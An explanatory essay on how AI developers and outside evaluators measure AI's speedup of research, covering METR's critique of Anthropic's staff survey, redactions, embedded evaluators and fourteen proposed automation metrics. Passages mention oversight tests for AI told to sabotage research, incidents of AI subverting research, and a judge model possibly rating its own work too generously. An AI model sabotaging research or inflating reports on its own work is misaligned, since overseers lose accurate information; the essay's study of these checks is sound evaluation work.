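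Real offers would be more convincing, and a company could combine them with random assignment. It would ask each employee for the lowest payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then draw a price at random and pay it to everyone who had asked for less. Employees would have no reason to exaggerate, since their answer affects only whether they get the deal and not how much it pays. If the company drew a separate price for each person, access would be random among people with the same asking price, so comparing their output would show whether AI is worth as much to the company as it is to them. The two values could differ a lot. Most of the developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using Cursor afterward even though AI had slowed them down during the trial, so a high asking price may partly reflect how pleasant AI makes the work. The company would also learn little about people who ask for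 more than it is willing to pay, and they are likely to be the heaviest users.

### Testing transcripts and a trial together

Deng proposed checking her transcript method against a trial to find out whether the time savings factor can predict the measured uplift. Using the same people and tasks for both would remove the differences that make METR's existing results hard to compare. Developers would list their tasks, and each task would be randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. A model judge would read the transcripts of the AI tasks and estimate how long they would have taken without AI. Timing the other tasks would show how long such work actually takes without it.

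Suppose tasks in a trial take an average of one hour with AI and two hours without it, and the judge estimates that the AI tasks would have taken three hours by hand. The transcript factor is 3 and the trial's factor is 2, so the judge's estimates are 1.5 times too high. A company could divide its other transcript estimates by 1.5 if the judge makes similar errors on them. Checking short and long tasks separately would help, because a judge that overestimates short tasks and underestimates long ones could look accurate on average.

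This correction would apply only to the judge's errors. The long tasks that developers refuse to do by hand would still be missing from the trial, and the judge may be least accurate on them. If developers chose half of the work in the company's logs only because AI made it quick, the corrected factor would still overstate the value of that work. The study could easily ask developers, before each assignment, whether they would still do the task if they had to do it by hand.

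The format of METR's November pilot could be used for a test that nobody has to refuse, because both groups use AI. The judge would read both groups' sessions and estimate how long each person's result would have taken by hand. If the judge is accurate about relative speed, its speedup factor for the Fable 5 group should be about 1.8 times its factor for the Opus 4.6 group at the same level of performance. A judge could pass that test and still overestimate both factors by the same proportion, so at least a few people would have to do the task without AI.

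## What outside reviewers can verify

Outsiders need a developer's cooperation to run experiments on its staff, but they can also review the estimates it has already made. In May 2026, METR published a review of the evidence Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its researchers. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

### A survey of 16 people

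In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be conclusive, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

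METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that five people first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no.

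| | Unlikely | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The survey's answer options were probably a bigger problem than the miscounted answer, which METR called a significant issue. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 people had thought it was 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result, and 40% is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

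METR also doubts that staff can judge these things accurately, because the developers in its 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up. It is especially sceptical when people who have spent little time using a model guess what it could do with better software. METR therefore wants Anthropic to state what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

It treats the small sample as a minor issue. If 10% of Anthropic's staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 people would include none of them nearly one time in five.

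The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety rules that requires stricter safeguards, and its first line said the answers would help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommends more neutral wording.

The follow-ups could have pushed answers in the same direction, since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR found no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also contacted only the five people with worrying answers, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other eleven had misread the question as asking about a harder threshold, Anthropic would not have found out.

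METR's remaining objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, since a model that couldn't automate AI research presumably couldn't automate dangerous research elsewhere. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it. It also notes that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone, for example by running every experiment while people choose the overall direction. The productivity gains of 30% to 700% reported for Opus 4.6 also came from 16 staff, presumably the same ones, and a model can double people's output even if it can't do any of their jobs.

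### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic privately shared more, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and its scores on the capabilities index, which METR found helpful but not enough. METR came to agree because of its own testing of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a key field of research.

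Evidence from the months of public use came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model. A company assessing a model it uses only internally won't have that evidence either. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that a survey like this would have identified a more dangerous model.

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to its risk report. Anthropic would state that one respondent never directly answered the question and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as in the survey. METR published one review of the original report and another that assumed these corrections. The second review drops two objections and keeps the rest.

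### The terms of the review

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. The team could ask Anthropic's staff about this material in a shared Slack channel. Under a mutual confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a right METR wants to exclude from future agreements.

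Readers can infer that Anthropic let serious criticism through. Anthropic would have found it hard to use its veto quietly, because METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, and people would have noticed if the review never appeared. Readers can't tell whether METR softened anything because it knew about the veto. Nothing is missing from METR's text, but most of the private evidence behind it has not been published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of that evidence.

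Later reviews stated more clearly what evidence was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. For the November assessment of research speed at Anthropic, METR reported that redacted information was important to its conclusions. It added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

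### Checks with published data

Outside reviewers can do some checks without special access. Anthropic publishes data on Claude use by task, country and region, so anyone can recalculate an economic estimate with different weights. Reviewers can also give Anthropic's time-estimation instructions to Claude and another company's model, then compare their estimates on public conversations. These checks would show whether a result depends on which model estimates the times or on an arbitrary choice, such as the cut-off for rare tasks that changed Anthropic's growth estimate from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points a year. They would not detect mistakes made before the data was published, for instance if Claude had sorted thousands of private conversations under the wrong task.

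### Controlled access to conversations

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations: METR, a Stanford laboratory, and an Oxford laboratory. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, but nobody outside the company could read them. Researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only categories of answers and the percentage of conversations in each.

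This kind of access can catch conclusions that depend on which questions the developer chose to ask. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. METR is using its share of the data to compare how long tasks took with different Claude models against Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers, but the estimates could still be too long overall.

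Outside researchers with controlled access can't open the conversations, so they can easily miss a badly worded question. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for outsiders. The outsiders instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. People in WildChat use AI more for casual and creative purposes than Claude users do, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

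Anthropic could review the studies for privacy, confidential information, information that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The agreements explicitly let researchers publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Anthropic altered or removed some categories describing how users got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of conversations in each study. These changes hardly matter for an estimate of time saved, but a study of misuse could lose most of its cases, since they might make up only one conversation in a thousand.

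### Access from inside the company

For its November assessment, METR could use data that Anthropic would not release even in aggregate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

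METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate because they don't have those models' scores. Unreleased models matter here because companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, as Toner and colleagues point out.

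METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7, with a range of 1.4 to 2.4 across the interval. The AI-caused increase could therefore be above or below Anthropic's safety threshold, which is a doubling caused by AI, even before allowing for any help that AI gave in the earlier period. The redactions prevent readers from narrowing this range.

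That assessment was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people with company hardware and office space, and describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

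| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| More internal information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Similar to an employee's | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact | METR |

METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. An embedded team could catch mistakes like the miscounted survey answer before publication, or compare what staff say about their productivity with their agents' logs. But the team has no access to customer data, so it can't read the conversations behind Anthropic's estimates of time saved by customers or its counts of misuse, and it would miss errors in how Claude classified those conversations.

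Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in evaluators having more influence.

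OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that OpenAI has not given them the employee-level access that Altman promised. The first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern may go unchecked for now.

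Apollo's agreement also allows it to publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A similar rule would seriously limit a review of research speed, because Anthropic's most direct evidence that people had caused its earlier jump in capabilities came from interviews.

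Interviews are also less useful if staff are afraid to talk. Before signing these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, remaining staff may be less willing to contradict the company's figures.

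### Fourteen proposed metrics

Reviewers could compare companies more easily if every company measured the same things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on such tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score |
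| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of review; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organization | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

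Developers commonly publish scores on research tasks and on tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also publishes staff surveys, and it released measures of how it divides its computing power and how well it oversees its agents with its automation index. OpenAI has reported how fast its coding agents' share of research computing power has grown. Both companies have described particular incidents, which shows that these incidents happen but not how often.

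No developer appears to publish regular figures for researchers' time, defects in AI's work, AI's part in major decisions or computing's share of research spending. Figures on researchers' time would be especially useful for estimating uplift because they would show how much of the job a coding speedup applies to. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to classify the activity on researchers' screens, though this would miss thinking away from the computer and raise privacy concerns. In its review, METR recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which correspond to two more of the 14.

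Each metric is ambiguous on its own. A company that spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else has a computing share of 80%. If chips become 50% more expensive and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86% without any extra automation. The number of researchers also doesn't have to fall as AI does more, because people become more valuable as long as some step still depends on them. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last step that depends on people could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

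They suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide figures. But averages can hide the company that matters most. If one of four companies raises its agents' share of computing power from 10% to 40% and the others stay at 10%, the average rises to only 17.5%. Even full publication would not settle how to respond to a high number. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies reporting such metrics have not proposed values at which they would limit automation.

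### Judges and incentives

Claude does much of the rating behind Anthropic's figures, including rating its own role in the company's research. It also answered the outside groups' questions in the spring pilot, so those studies still relied on Anthropic's model, although they were independent of its staff.

A judge model from another company would help show whether Claude is too generous to its own work. It wouldn't remove every error, since the OpenAI models in METR's transcript study still tended to credit abandoned work. A more direct test for favouritism would be to give Claude identical pieces of work, randomly labelled as Claude's or a person's, and compare the ratings.

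Human reviewers would need to check low ratings as well as high ones, because checking only the high ones would repeat the problem with the survey follow-ups. If reviewers rejected a fifth of the cases rated as led by Claude, Anthropic's 26% would fall to about 21%. If they also found that a tenth of the remaining work belonged in that group, the figure would instead rise to about 28%.

A company may have reasons to report both high and low figures. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and perhaps omit weak ones, but also think companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company can give high and low figures without falsifying anything, by choosing different measures for different audiences. Anthropic's share filing reports a 45-fold increase in code per engineer, while its April system card puts the speedup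 in overall progress at less than twofold, and both figures could be accurate. A company could make this kind of selective reporting harder by fixing its questions, sample and rules for follow-ups before it sees any answers, and by giving investors and safety reviewers the same results.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so even an unpaid evaluator might worry about losing access after a harsh report, and payment adds to that pressure. Anthropic lists independence among its criteria, but it will pay directly for the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against other significant commercial ties of this kind.

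Anthropic's defence of its November redactions is also hard for outsiders to judge. If the details would help other developers go faster, publishing them could increase the danger METR was trying to measure, but Anthropic would also have purely commercial reasons to hide them. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions without publishing the details.
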